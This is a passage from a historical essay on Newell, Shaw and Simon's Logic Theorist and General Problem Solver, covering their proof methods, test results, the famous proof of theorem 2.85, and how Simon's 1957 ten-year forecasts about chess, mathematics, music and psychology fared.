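# The Logic Theorist, the General Problem Solver and early overoptimism about AI

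## The Logic Theorist and its proof of theorem 2.85

The Logic Theorist (LT) was a computer program that searched for proofs in symbolic logic. Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon designed it in 1955 and 1956, and some historians regard it as the first artificial intelligence program. In 1957 they began the General Problem Solver (GPS), which they intended to work on many kinds of problems. In November of that year, Simon forecast that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. The programs and the forecast have become a stock example of early overoptimism about AI. Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), places the two programs in the first of the field's "seasons of hope and despair".

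Simon was a political scientist at the Carnegie Institute of Technology in Pittsburgh who studied how people in organisations make decisions. Newell and Shaw, a systems programmer, worked at the RAND Corporation, a research institute in Santa Monica with close ties to the US Air Force. Simon's memoir *Allen Newell* (1997) dates Newell's commitment to the subject to a RAND seminar in September 1954, where Oliver Selfridge described a running program that learned to recognise letters. Newell set out to write a chess program, but the group moved to geometry and then to logic, because logic involves no diagrams and they would not have to simulate sight. Simon (1991) recalls in *Models of My Life* that he happened to have *Principia Mathematica* on his bookshelf. In this work, published from 1910 to 1913, Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell derived mathematics from logic. Its chapter 2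 proves sixty-odd theorems of propositional logic, which became LT's material.

### How LT searched for a proof

Propositional logic deals with whole statements and the words that join them: "not" (¬), "or" (∨) and "implies" (→). *Principia* defines p → q as ¬p ∨ q, which is definition 1.01, and starts from five axioms:

- 1.2: (p ∨ p) → p
- 1.3: q → (p ∨ q)
- 1.4: (p ∨ q) → (q ∨ p)
- 1.5: (p ∨ (q ∨ r)) → (q ∨ (p ∨ r))
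- 1.6: (q → r) → ((p ∨ q) → (p ∨ r))

New theorems can be derived from these by three kinds of step. The first is to replace every occurrence of a variable with the same expression, which can be any expression. The second is to replace an implication with its definition, or the reverse. The third is to infer B from A and A → B, which is known as modus ponens and which Newell, Shaw and Simon called detachment.

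There is a far easier way to find out whether a formula of this kind is a theorem. A truth table lists every combination of true and false for the variables and checks the formula in each. The table is an algorithm: it always finishes, and always with the right answer. Newell, Shaw and Simon deliberately did without it. They wanted to simulate what people do when they have no systematic procedure to fall back on, and so they built LT around heuristics, procedures that may solve a problem but do not guarantee it. (The logician Hao Wang, who cared only about getting the proofs, soon wrote a much faster program.)

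LT worked backwards, from the theorem it had to prove towards the axioms and earlier theorems in its memory. It had four methods. Substitution looks for a stored theorem that becomes the goal when suitable expressions replace its variables. If the goal is B, detachment looks for a stored theorem of the form A → B and makes A the new subproblem. The other two methods, forward and backward chaining, apply when the goal is an implication, a → c. Forward chaining looks for a stored theorem a → b, which leaves b → c to prove, and backward chaining looks for b → c, which leaves a → b.

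All four methods depend on a matching process, which compares two expressions from the main connective downwards and tries to make them identical. For example, theorem 2.01, (p → ¬p) → ¬p, has the same main connective as axiom 1.2, (A ∨ A) → A. Substituting ¬p for A makes the right-hand sides identical and turns the axiom into (¬p ∨ ¬p) → ¬p. The left-hand sides still have different connectives, but definition 1.01 turns ¬p ∨ ¬p into p → ¬p, which completes the match. To save effort, LT first applied a crude similarity test, which counted features such as the variables on each side, and skipped theorems that looked unpromising.

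An executive routine set the order in which the program tried its methods. It first tried substitution on the original problem with every stored theorem. If that failed, it tried detachment, and each time detachment produced a subproblem, it immediately tried to prove the subproblem by substitution. If substitution failed, it added the subproblem to a list. The routine did the same with forward chaining and backward chaining, then took the next subproblem from the list and began again. It stopped when it found a proof, ran out of time or memory, or emptied the list.

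Theorem 2.45, ¬(p ∨ q) → ¬p, shows the methods together. Substitution fails. Detachment then comes upon theorem 2.16, (A → B) → (¬B → ¬A), whose right-hand side matches the goal if A is p and B is p ∨ q. The left-hand side, p → (p ∨ q), becomes the subproblem, and substitution proves it immediately from theorem 2.2. Written forwards, the proof runs:

1. p → (p ∨ q), by substitution in theorem 2.2
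2. (p → (p ∨ q)) → (¬(p ∨ q) → ¬p), by substitution in theorem 2.16
3. ¬(p ∨ q) → ¬p, by detachment from lines 1 and 2

### From index cards to the JOHNNIAC

"LT" refers to several things developed over about two years, which popular accounts tend to conflate. On 15 December 1955 Simon produced the first proof by hand, following the rules as a machine would. Within weeks he wrote to the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot that this simulated machine had proved the first twenty-five or so theorems of *Principia*. In January 1956 he gathered his wife, his three children and some graduate students in a Carnegie building and gave each an index card containing one routine of the program or one part of its memory. Each person carried out the card's instructions when called on, and the group proved the theorems it was given.

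The written specification followed in the summer, in a notation for a machine that did not exist. Meanwhile, Newell and Shaw were devising a programming language that could run on RAND's computer, the JOHNNIAC. On 9 August 1956 the JOHNNIAC printed LT's first complete proof, of theorem 2.01. The runs that made the program well known came later and were published in 1957.

LT was not quite a working program when Newell and Simon took it to the Dartmouth workshop that summer, the meeting for which John McCarthy had coined the phrase "artificial intelligence". They stayed about a week, handed round the description and showed some early debugging output. Most people there had less to show. In his autobiography, Simon mentions only one other concrete scheme, a theorem prover that Trenchard More had designed and simulated by hand. Even so, the reception was cool. Pamela McCorduck, in her history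 *Machines Who Think*, concluded that hardly anyone but Newell and Simon saw the program's long-range significance, and Simon later admitted that the two of them had probably been arrogant about it. When someone proposed that McCarthy alone should report on the workshop to a meeting of radio engineers in September, they objected loudly and won the right to present a paper of their own.

### The test on chapter 2

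In a May 1956 report, three months before the first machine proof, Newell and Simon wrote that hand simulation suggested LT would prove the sixty-odd theorems of chapter 2.

*Empirical Explorations of the Logic Theory Machine* (1957) describes the main test, in which Newell, Shaw and Simon gave LT the first 52 theorems of the chapter in order. It proved 38 of them, or 73 per cent. Seventeen proofs took one step, a substitution in a formula already in memory. Nineteen took two steps, as 2.45 does, and two took three. The effort rose steeply with the length of the proof. The paper explains that LT's methods could not prove one of the fourteen remaining theorems, 2.13, however long it ran.

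The test conditions also made LT's task easier. When LT attempted a theorem, its memory held every earlier theorem in the chapter, including those it had failed to prove. Whitehead and Russell had also arranged their results in a helpful order, so LT only had to find the last step or two of a proof, rather than build a long one from the axioms. This is a fair way to test a student working through a textbook, and Newell, Shaw and Simon wanted a similar test, but saying that LT "proved 38 of the theorems of *Principia*" makes the achievement sound greater than it was.

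Newell, Shaw and Simon compared LT with exhaustive search. They imagined a procedure that starts from the axioms and generates every possible proof, shortest first, until it reaches the desired theorem. They called it the British Museum algorithm, after the monkeys who, given typewriters and enough time, would reproduce all the books in the British Museum. Only six of the chapter's theorems would appear among the first thousand or so it generated. They guessed that the whole chapter might require a hundred million proofs, which would take JOHNNIAC hundreds of thousands of years. The estimate was very rough, as they acknowledged, and the comparison favors LT, because the imaginary procedure begins with five axioms while LT could use all the earlier theorems. Still, blind search was hopeless even on elementary logic, and a few rules about where to look allowed LT to prove many of the same theorems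 within minutes.

Two reconstructions made in 2026 now allow some checking. Shrager (2026), in *Executable Archaeology*, published in March, ran a version of LT that Einar Stefferud of RAND had rewritten for teaching in 1963. It proved 16 of 23 theorems, seven of which came from later chapters. In November Moews and Shrager (2026), in a second paper called *Executable Archaeology*, went back to the 1956 specification, which no computer had ever run, and made it executable. They gave both versions the original test of 52 theorems, again with all earlier theorems supplied:

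| Version of LT | Theorems proved, of 52 |
|---|---|
| 1956 specification, run in 2026 | 40 |
| 1957 program on the JOHNNIAC | 38 |
| 1963 teaching version, run in 2026 | 33, and 2 doubtful |

The 1957 figure looks sound, since the same design gives nearly the same score seventy years later. The 1956 expectation does not, because even the repaired specification misses twelve of the 52 theorems, at least within the limit of fifty substitution attempts that Moews set for each. Five of the misses (2.13, 2.15, 2.16, 2.17 and 2.31) are among the first twenty-five theorems, roughly the stretch that Simon told de Groot his hand simulation had covered. The rules he was following that winter may have differed from the published ones, and a person simulating the machine probably also corrects its errors quietly. As published, the substitution routine could endlessly try to replace a variable with an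 expression containing that same variable. Moews had to fix this before the program would work, but no human simulator would have followed it for long. The program as specified also could not print a proof, only report that one existed.

The rebuilt program could not prove theorem 2.16, which LT's proof of 2.45 uses. This failure shows how much the supplied theorems mattered.

The 1963 version also has incorrect chaining rules, which let it print a "proof" of 2.13, the theorem that LT's methods cannot prove. The sixteen successes in Shrager's March run include this one, so the true score is probably a little lower.

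### Theorem 2.85

LT's most celebrated result, its improved proof of theorem 2.85, lies outside this test. The 52 theorems end at 2.64, and 2.85 is the second-to-last in the chapter. The improved proof therefore cannot have been one of the 38 proofs, though summaries that mention them together give that impression.

The theorem is:

((p ∨ q) → (p ∨ r)) → (p ∨ (q → r))

It is easy to see that it holds. If p is true, the right-hand side is true and there is nothing more to show. If p is false, p ∨ q comes down to q and p ∨ r to r, and both sides become q → r. *Principia* does not allow that kind of argument, and from its axioms the theorem takes some work. Whitehead and Russell proceed as follows:

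1. ((p ∨ q) → r) → (q → r), from axiom 1.3
2. ¬p → ((p ∨ r) → r), from theorem 2.55
3. ¬p → (((p ∨ q) → (p ∨ r)) → ((p ∨ q) → r)), from line 2
4. ¬p → (((p ∨ q) → (p ∨ r)) → (q → r)), from lines 1 and 3 by theorem 2.83
5. ((p ∨ q) → (p ∨ r)) → (¬p → (q → r)), exchanging the two hypotheses
6. ((p ∨ q) → (p ∨ r)) → (p ∨ (q → r)), by theorem 2.54

The six steps are in effect an argument by cases, since lines 2 to 4 each begin with "if p is false". The computer scientist Vaughan Pratt (2011), in *Has Principia Mathematica been formally verified?*, called the steps "arguably obscure".

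Simon described LT's proof in a letter to Russell in September 1957. Written out, it is:

1. q → (p ∨ q), which is axiom 1.3
2. ((p ∨ q) → (p ∨ r)) → (q → (p ∨ r)), by detachment from line 1 and theorem 2.06
3. (¬q ∨ (p ∨ r)) → (p ∨ (¬q ∨ r)), by substitution in axiom 1.5
4. ((p ∨ q) → (p ∨ r)) → (p ∨ (q → r)), by chaining lines 2 and 3

The last line uses definition 1.01 to read q → (p ∨ r) as ¬q ∨ (p ∨ r), and ¬q ∨ r as q → r. Simon's letter, as printed, cites theorem 2.05 for the detachment. That must be a slip, because line 2 follows not from 2.05 but from the next theorem, 2.06, which is (p → q) → ((q → r) → (p → r)).

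This proof is a real improvement. ¬p does not appear in it, and everything it uses was available to Whitehead and Russell by the start of the chapter. The search took the JOHNNIAC less than five minutes. The proof is also the sort LT was built to find, with one chaining, one detachment and a substitution, and the useful theorem was already in memory. It was a single case, and Simon told Russell that LT's proofs were otherwise "pretty close" to those in the book.

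### Russell's replies and the journal's refusal

Simon first wrote to Russell on 2 October 1956 and enclosed the paper on LT. Russell replied a month later that he was delighted, and wished he and Whitehead had known of the possibility before they "wasted ten years doing it by hand". He added that he was quite willing to believe a machine could do everything in deductive logic. Simon sent him the proof of 2.85 in his letter of 9 September 1957. BRACERS's *Record Detail for 80426* (2011), an entry in the catalogue of Russell's papers, lists *Empirical Explorations* as an enclosure. Simon also reported that LT solved problems more elegantly with a short list of well-chosen theorems than with all the earlier ones. He took this as evidence that the learned man and the wise man are not always the same person, and wrote that he was not sure schoolboys should be told.

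Russell replied on 21 September that he was delighted by "the superiority of your machine to Whitehead and me". He agreed about the schoolboys, asking how anyone could expect them to learn sums if they knew that machines did them better.

Histories of AI usually take Russell's delight at face value, as Simon did. But Albert Lewis of the Russell Editorial Project, in *Problem-Solving*, his review of Simon's autobiography, found a "sardonic touch" in both replies and thought Simon had missed it. The remark about ten wasted years certainly reads better that way. The second letter is harder to judge, because Simon had made the joke about schoolboys first and Russell was returning it. Either way, Russell did not discuss the proof, so his letters are poor evidence that a leading logician thought LT had done something important in logic.

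Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote up the new proof as a short note, listing "L. T." as first author. The working-paper version is dated 13 January 1958. The *Journal of Symbolic Logic* rejected the note. One explanation is that the journal would not print a paper with a computer program among its authors, and another is that it saw no point in a new proof of an elementary theorem.

Simon supports the second account. In his autobiography, he names the editor, Stephen Kleene, and says Kleene rejected the paper because the methods of *Principia* were outmoded, so proving a theorem with them was no accomplishment and the paper contained no new result. Simon was writing more than thirty years later and was still annoyed, but he had been directly involved in the exchange. The co-author story has weaker support. Pratt traced it to a bookseller's page quoting the Babbage Institute, a centre for the history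 of computing, and to a later book on computational discovery. Neither source came from anyone involved in the correspondence. The working paper confirms that the program's name was on the note, which explains how the story could have arisen, but it doesn't show why Kleene refused.

None of these accounts quotes Kleene's letter, which would settle the matter. Kleene may well have disliked the byline too, but Simon's reason is enough to explain the rejection. Logicians saw nothing new in a shorter derivation of a theorem that an eight-line truth table can verify. The journal had also already reviewed the 1956 paper on LT, in September 1957, and the reviewer, Andrzej Ehrenfeucht, had complained of unclear writing and missing definitions.

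## The General Problem Solver

Newell, Shaw and Simon had two reasons to go beyond LT. Its heuristics suited only symbolic logic, and they came largely from its designers' impressions of how they themselves solved problems. LT's ability to find proofs was little evidence that people find them in the same way. *Human Problem Solving*, Simon and Newell's review of their theory as of 1970, described the evidence on this point as slender. The three hoped to address both problems with GPS by separating its problem-solving method from its information about any one subject and designing it to follow the steps that people actually took.

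To find out what those steps were, they asked college students to solve logic problems while thinking aloud. The method was risky because psychologists had discredited introspection some fifty years earlier. But the students only had to say what they were trying to do and which rule they were considering, not explain how their minds worked. The researchers could then compare the transcript, or protocol, with a program's printed record of its own steps.

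### How far GPS had got by November 1957

Histories date GPS to 1957, for the idea, or to 1959, for the published report. The thinking-aloud experiments had begun by early 1957. That summer, as Simon recalled, he and Newell drew the program's central idea from one subject's protocol. The programming-language catalogue hopl.info lists a working paper from the same year, *Preliminary Description of General Problem Solving Program - I*, but gives no month.

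The first version, GPS-1, ran on the JOHNNIAC. Newell (1963), in *A Guide to the General Problem-Solver Program GPS-2-2*, dated its development to 1957 but did not say when it first ran. In the February 1963 preface, he described GPS as a central part of RAND's work on AI "during the past five years", which points to the beginning of 1958. A thirty-page draft of the full account, Newell and Simon's *Report on a General Problem-Solving Program* (1958), is dated 30 December, and the file list at Bitsavers, an archive of old computer documents, dates RAND's version to February 1959. Newell, Shaw and Simon presented the paper in Paris that June, and the magazine Computers and Automation (1959) printed it in July.

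By 14 November 1957, the day of Simon's forecasts, they therefore had the idea of GPS and perhaps a written design, but there is no sign that the program had solved anything on a computer. GPS may have made Simon more confident, but the results he could cite were LT's.

### Objects, operators and differences

GPS treated every problem as turning one object into another. An object could be a chess position or a logical expression. An operator was anything that changed one object into another, such as a legal chess move or a saw, which changes logs into boards. A difference was a feature in which the current object and the desired one did not match.

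The program's main heuristic was means-ends analysis. It found a difference between the current state and the goal, then chose an operator to reduce that difference. Newell, Shaw and Simon illustrated this with a father who wants to take his son to nursery school. The difference is one of distance, which a car can reduce. Each obstacle then becomes a smaller problem of the same kind. The car won't start without a new battery, a repair shop has batteries, and he telephones to tell the shop he needs one.

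To choose an operator, GPS consulted a table of connections, which listed the operators that could reduce each difference. It worked with three types of goal:

- **Transform** object *a* into object *b*. GPS compares the two and picks the most important difference. It sets up a goal of reducing that difference, and if this produces a new object *c*, it sets up another goal of transforming *c* into *b*.
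- **Reduce** a difference between *a* and *b*. GPS looks in the table for a relevant operator and sets up a goal of applying it.
- **Apply** an operator to *a*. If *a* has the form that the operator requires, GPS produces the result. If not, it sets up a goal of transforming *a* into that form.

A goal of applying an operator could therefore lead back to a goal of transforming an object, and the cycle could repeat to any depth. GPS evaluated each goal before working on it and could reject it, for example if the new difference was no easier to reduce than the one it was already working on.

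### A worked example

In one of the published examples, GPS had to turn R ∧ (¬P → Q) into (Q ∨ P) ∧ R, where ∧ means "and". It had twelve rules of logic as operators, of which this problem involves three:

- Rule 1 swaps the two sides of an "and" or an "or".
- Rule 5 turns A ∨ B into ¬(¬A ∧ ¬B), or the reverse.
- Rule 6 turns A → B into ¬A ∨ B, or the reverse.

GPS also had a ranking of differences. A missing or extra variable mattered most, followed by the number of times a variable occurred, negation, the connective, the grouping and finally the position of the parts. Any difference between whole expressions took priority over any difference between their parts.

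The first goal was to transform the given expression into the target. R stood on the left of the whole expression and belonged on the right, so GPS set up a second goal, to reduce this difference in position. The table of connections suggested rule 1, and applying it became the third goal. The fourth was to fit the expression to the rule's required form, A ∧ B. It fitted, with R as A and ¬P → Q as B, so GPS made the swap and compared the result with the target again. The whole solution took sixteen goals:

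| Goals | Difference found | Operator | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | R is on the wrong side | Rule 1 | (¬P → Q) ∧ R |
| 5–9 | → where the target has ∨ | Rule 5 | Rejected |
| 10–11 | The same | Rule 6 | (P ∨ Q) ∧ R |
| 12–15 | P and Q are in the wrong order | Rule 1 | (Q ∨ P) ∧ R |
| 16 | None | None | Solved |

The rejected attempt shows why GPS needed to evaluate its goals. Rule 5 can change a connective, but only in an expression that already contains ∨ or a negated ∧. To use it here, GPS would first have had to replace the arrow, which was the purpose of applying the rule. It dropped the goal and applied rule 6, which turned ¬P → Q into ¬¬P ∨ Q. The double negation cancels, leaving P ∨ Q.

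The same three types of goal also worked on trigonometry, once GPS was given a different set of objects and operators. GPS needed 33 goals to show that (tan x + cot x) sin x cos x equals 1. A student who knows to turn everything into sines and cosines can do this in a few lines. GPS found roughly the same route, but its developers said it did so in a "cumbersome fashion". They also warned that the printed examples concentrated on the correct path and left out much of the trial and error.

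Means-ends analysis looks only one step ahead, so GPS had a second heuristic, planning. GPS removed some of the detail from a problem, solved the simplified version and used the solution as a plan for the original. For example, to turn (R → ¬P) ∧ (¬R → Q) into ¬(¬Q ∧ P), GPS ignored the connectives, the negations and the order of the letters. It then had to get from (PR)(QR) to (PQ). The first plan failed when GPS tried to carry it out. The second plan, which worked, was to separate the two halves and then chain them together through R. Such a plan breaks one long search into several short ones, which saves a lot of effort when the number of possibilities grows exponentially with the length of the solution.

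### Comparing GPS with a student

Newell and Simon used this same problem in their best-known comparison of the program with a human subject, *GPS, a Program That Simulates Human Thought* (1961). They compared the program's trace with the protocol of a student working on the problem.

The student first considered rule 8, which keeps one half of an "and" and discards the other, but decided against it because he would lose either P or Q. GPS tried the rule on each half and rejected both results for the same reason. Both then turned to rule 7, which can combine two halves that share a term, and used rule 6 to replace the arrows with ∨. But this left ¬R in one half and R in the other, so rule 7 still did not fit. Both tried to change the sign of R by reversing the replacement on the right, but that brought back the arrow and left them stuck.

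Unlike GPS, which dealt with each arrow under a separate goal, the student replaced both in a single step. He also remarked afterwards that he should have changed only the left-hand side. GPS had no way to reconsider a finished step in this way.

The agreement is more impressive because neither the student nor GPS was making progress. The successful plan begins with rule 8, which both had rejected. Two competent problem solvers may arrive at the same solution, but a shared series of mistakes suggests that they work in a similar way. Still, this was part of one student's work on one problem, and Newell, Shaw and Simon had designed GPS to fit protocols of this kind. The comparison shows that GPS could closely describe a stretch of human reasoning, but it is much weaker evidence that GPS could predict what another person would do with another problem.

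### From logic to eleven tasks

In 1959, Newell, Shaw and Simon claimed that GPS could solve logic problems much harder than their sixteen-goal example, simplify algebraic expressions and integrate fairly simple ones using a table. They also saw "some hope" that it might manage the common-sense thinking of everyday life, citing only the story about the nursery school. They listed what was missing, too. Chess, for example, would require goals about features such as control of the centre. GPS would also have to learn the special heuristics of each subject, and it could do almost none of this yet.

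Progress was slow. By 1963 GPS had outgrown the JOHNNIAC's 4,096 words of memory and moved to larger IBM machines, but the version that Newell documented had complete task information for only two tasks, logic and the missionaries and cannibals puzzle. The general part of the program took up about 4,700 words. Logic needed another 2,100 and the puzzle another 900. Memory was still tight. Each goal used 100 to 150 words, so the working space of at most 16,000 words could hold only between 100 and 200 goals, even if GPS stored nothing else there.

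The fullest test came in *GPS* (1969), a book by George Ernst and Newell that grew out of a 1966 thesis at Carnegie. They tried a revised program on eleven kinds of task. Seven were puzzles:

- missionaries and cannibals crossing a river
- a father and two sons crossing a river
- the Tower of Hanoi
- a monkey trying to reach some bananas
- turning over three coins until they match
- measuring out water with two jugs
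- the seven bridges of Königsberg

The other four were symbolic integration, proving a theorem in first-order logic (which adds "all" and "some" to propositional logic), parsing a sentence and continuing a series of letters.

GPS solved an example of every task except the seven bridges problem. Euler had shown in the eighteenth century that no walk crosses each bridge exactly once. GPS could search for such a walk, but it could not prove that none existed.

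These were small problems that people could solve without a computer. The monkey has to walk to a box, push it under the bananas, climb up and take them. With three missionaries, three cannibals and a boat for two, the shortest solution is eleven crossings. Ernst and Newell wanted to know whether one program could deal with such different tasks, and they found that it could.

Before GPS could start on a task, however, someone had to decide what counted as an object, write the operators, define the differences and rank them by difficulty. Newell's instructions for adding a task to the 1963 version cover nearly twenty lists and routines. Some of these choices contained much of the solution. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. If the programmer ranks the position of the largest disc as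 the most important difference, then the next largest and so on, means-ends analysis leads straight to the answer. But seeing that the largest disc should take priority is the main insight a person needs to solve the puzzle.

GPS could take over a little of this work. In logic, a program could compare the two sides of each rule and fill in the table of connections itself, and Simon recalled that the group also found ways for GPS to build operators from a small set of simpler ones. But a person still had to supply the starting set and the description of the problem. *Some issues of representation in a general problem solver* (Ernst and Newell, 1967) discusses the difficulty of finding a form of description broad enough to express many tasks, yet simple enough for the program's methods to work on. Extending GPS to new tasks made this balance harder to keep.

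GPS also had trouble controlling its search. It tended to go deeper and deeper into subgoals, and the upper levels of the program had no way to regain control. From the mid-1960s, Newell's group looked for a solution in production systems, programs made of rules of the form "if this is the case, do that". A rule can act whenever its condition holds, so the program can respond to something else without first finishing a long chain of subgoals. Newell moved on to new programs of this kind, and the 1969 book was in effect the final report on GPS.

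### The argument about the name

In April 1976 the AI researcher Drew McDermott published the paper *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, which, according to Dr. Dobb's, concentrates on three mistakes made by people in his field. One was the "wishful mnemonic", a name that describes what a programmer hopes a piece of code will do. McDermott gave GPS as an example. He complained that its name had caused a lot of needless excitement and suggested "Local-Feature-Guided Network Searcher" instead. This is a fair description, since GPS used particular differences between objects to search a network of possible steps.

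Newell, Shaw and Simon explained in 1959 that they called GPS "general" because it kept its heuristics separate from the subject matter and could use the same ones on different subjects. They did not claim that it could solve any problem, so they were not hiding the program's limits. But their explanation does not really answer McDermott, who was concerned with the effect of the name. "General Problem Solver" sounds like a description of what the program can do, and many more people hear the name than read the paper. Newell wrote in 1963 that the name expressed an "aspiration" to handle a wide range of tasks as well as a fact about the program's organisation.

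### What later programs took from GPS

Researchers continued to use means-ends analysis after GPS. In 1971 Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson at the Stanford Research Institute used it in STRIPS, a planner developed for the robot Shakey. STRIPS described each action by the conditions it required and the changes it made. It looked for an action that would reduce the difference between the current situation and the goal, and if the conditions for that action did not hold, it made them the next goal. GPS had alternated in a similar way between reducing a difference and applying an operator.

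Newell returned to the approach in Soar, the system he worked on for the last decade of his life. Soar kept GPS's idea of a problem space, which consists of the possible states of a problem and the operators that lead from one state to another, but it could use several spaces to solve a single problem. If Soar had no operator to apply, or could not choose between several, it reached an impasse and set up a subgoal in a new space to resolve it. It could also learn by storing the results of its problem solving as new rules.

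## Simon and Newell's ten-year forecasts of 1957

On 14 November 1957 Simon spoke at a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. Operations research applies mathematics to practical decisions, such as how to schedule a factory. Simon gave the address alone, but he and Newell had developed its content together. The published version, Simon and Newell's *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958), describes this joint work by citing a verse from Genesis in which the voice is Jacob's but the hands are Esau's.

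Simon made four forecasts for the next ten years:

1. A computer would be "the world's chess champion", unless the rules barred it from competing.
2. A computer would "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem".
3. A computer would "write music that will be accepted by critics as possessing considerable aesthetic value".
4. Most psychological theories would "take the form of computer programs", or else of "qualitative statements about the characteristics of computer programs".

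He then made a larger claim, that the world already had machines that think, learn and create, and that "in a visible future" they would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind. He gave no date for this, so nobody can mark it right or wrong.

### From working programs to the human mind

The argument, much of which the economics blog Conversable Economist reprints, started from a weakness in the audience's own field. Operations research dealt with well-structured problems, which people can state in numbers and solve by a known and practicable method. Most of an executive's decisions are ill-structured. A sick-leave policy has to be written in words, nobody has an agreed measure of how good a school system is, and most practical problems have no workable algorithm. Yet people deal with such problems every day, using what they call judgement and intuition.

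Simon and Newell then claimed that researchers were discovering how people do this. People use heuristics, they argued, and programmers could give a computer heuristics too. If so, intuition, insight and learning were no longer unique to people.

Simon and Newell's evidence was a short list of working programs, and they warned that successful examples were "still very few". They could describe LT most fully. GPS had not yet solved anything on a computer. Oliver Selfridge and G. P. Dinneen had written a program that learned to tell the letter O from the letter A. One computer designed small electric motors for a manufacturer, another played fairly good checkers, and several played rudimentary chess. The ILLIAC, a computer at the University of Illinois, composed music, and a "competent judge" had told Simon that the result was aesthetically interesting.

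Simon based the forecasts on these programs and on the speed of research, for which he gave no figure. There was hardly a trend to measure, because LT had produced its first proof on a machine only fifteen months earlier and each of the other programs did one narrow job.

The forecasts also assumed that the methods behind these small successes would work on much harder tasks without great changes. Newell, Shaw and Simon stated this assumption in 1958, writing that "only moderate extrapolation is required from the capacities of programs already in existence". The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus later quoted the passage against them in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965). The programs were good evidence that computers could do some things that had seemed to require human thought, but much weaker evidence about how long the harder things would take.

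### Bellman's letter

Richard Bellman, a mathematician at RAND, objected to Simon and Newell's paper in a letter that reached the journal in March 1958, *On “Heuristic Problem Solving,” by Simon and Newell* (1958). The paper ended by announcing that the way was open "to make the computer coextensive with the human mind" (quoted in Acquisition Talk's *General AI and the principle of optimism*). Bellman offered a rule to anyone who wants to be honoured as a prophet in his own time and country, which he called the Principle of Optimism: "Never make negative predictions."

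Bellman's more serious complaint was about vocabulary. According to Gigerenzer and Goldstein's *Herbert Simon on mind as computer*, he thought it irresponsible to say that machines think, learn and create without carefully explaining what those words mean for a machine. In *Reply*, Simon and Newell (1958) answered charges that their predictions were incorrect, irresponsible and sensationalist. They wrote that they had not explained the words because the words meant "exactly what they mean when they denote behavior of humans".

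That answer was clear, but it made their claim harder to defend. LT's selective search resembled something people do when they look for a proof. It is less obvious that LT's best result, a shorter proof of a textbook theorem, counts as creating in the ordinary sense of the word.

### Chess

The ten years ended in November 1967 with no computer near the world chess title. The strongest program was Richard Greenblatt's, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In January 1968 Seymour Papert, an AI researcher at MIT, defended his field in a draft memo, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*. Papert (1968) rated Greenblatt's program as playing "creditably good tournament chess", a level far below the world champion's.

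In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov by 3½ to 2½ over six games. Sullivan (1997) pointed out in *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions*, a message to a mailing list that October, that the championship had not been at stake. This is a small objection, because Kasparov was the highest-rated player in the world and Simon had made an exception for rules that kept computers out. If beating the best human player in a match is enough, the forecast came true after thirty-nine and a half years, nearly thirty years late.

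The chess forecast did not come true in the way Simon and Newell had expected. They had based their argument on programs that look at a few promising possibilities, as people do, whereas Deep Blue could examine 200 million positions a second. Fernand Gobet, who worked with Simon in the 1990s, recalled in his obituary *Herbert A. Simon* (2001) that Simon was pleased with the result but disappointed by the reliance on brute force.

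In print, Simon put more weight on Deep Blue's knowledge. In their part of *The Implications of Kasparov Vs. Deep Blue* (Seirawan, Simon and Munakata, 1997), Simon and Toshinori Munakata asked why Deep Blue had improved since its match with Kasparov the year before. Its speed had doubled, but each further ply (one move by one player) multiplied the number of positions by about four or five, so the doubling let it search at most half a ply deeper. They concluded that most of the improvement came from better chess knowledge, such as recognising different kinds of position and valuing the pieces accordingly. This explains the difference between the two matches well, but it does not show that the same knowledge could have beaten Kasparov without the enormous search.

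### An important new theorem

LT's proof of theorem 2.85 was a new proof of an old theorem, and the other example people cited in the 1960s was just as elementary. The cybernetician Ross Ashby praised a computer's proof that the base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal. If AB = AC, triangle ABC is congruent to its mirror image ACB, so the angles at B and C are equal. Ashby believed the greatest mathematicians had missed this proof for two thousand years, but Dreyfus pointed out that it goes back to Pappus, in about AD 300. Papert added that no computer had found it. People arrived at it by hand while trying out rules that Marvin Minsky proposed at the Dartmouth workshop in 1956.

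Nothing here meets the forecast, so it had failed by the end of 1967. The first serious candidate came in 1996. In the 1930s Herbert Robbins had asked whether three equations are enough to define Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". Two of them say that order and grouping make no difference to ∨. The third is:

¬(¬(p ∨ q) ∨ ¬(p ∨ ¬q)) = p

Software from Argonne National Laboratory proved that the three are enough, settling a problem that had been open for some sixty years. Sullivan chose this as the closest match to Simon's forecast but noted that the program had not discovered the theorem, because Robbins had already stated it. The proof fulfilled the forecast in 1996 if "discover" can mean finding a proof, but not if the program had to come up with the theorem itself, or if the theorem was not important enough.

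### Music and psychology

The other two forecasts are too vague to assign a fulfillment date. Simon did not say how many critics had to approve of the music, or what would count as "considerable" value. He did test the music forecast, though. He told Doug Stewart of the magazine Omni that he had played records of two computer compositions from Illinois, the *ILLIAC Suite* and the *Computer Cantata*, to several professional musicians without telling them what they were hearing, and that they found the music aesthetically interesting (Stewart, 1994, *Herbert A. Simon*).

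Simon sensibly hid the origin of the music, but he picked the judges himself, and they were musicians rather than critics. He had also lowered the standard, since by 1994 he remembered the forecast as being about "music of aesthetic interest". By that standard, he could have declared it fulfilled at the banquet, where he told the audience that a competent judge already found the ILLIAC's music interesting. His test does not show that critics had accepted computer music by 1967 in the sense he originally described.

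The forecast that most theories in psychology would take the form of programs had clearly failed by then, since simulation was rare even in two of the places most favourable to it. Gigerenzer and Goldstein went through the annual reports of Harvard's Center for Cognitive Studies, whose co-founder George Miller supported the new approach. They found little about computer simulation in the 1960s, and the centre was still running no simulations of thought in 1969. In 1965–66 its computer was used for an average of 83 hours a week, 56 of them for debugging and maintenance. At Simon's own university, most of the younger psychologists whom he and Newell tried to win over stayed close to behaviourism.

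Psychologists widely accepted the idea of the mind as a computer after personal computers reached their laboratories in the late 1970s. This still does not establish when the forecast came true, because Simon had also allowed "qualitative statements" about programs, and almost any theory that describes thinking as information processing could qualify.

### Dreyfus and the replies

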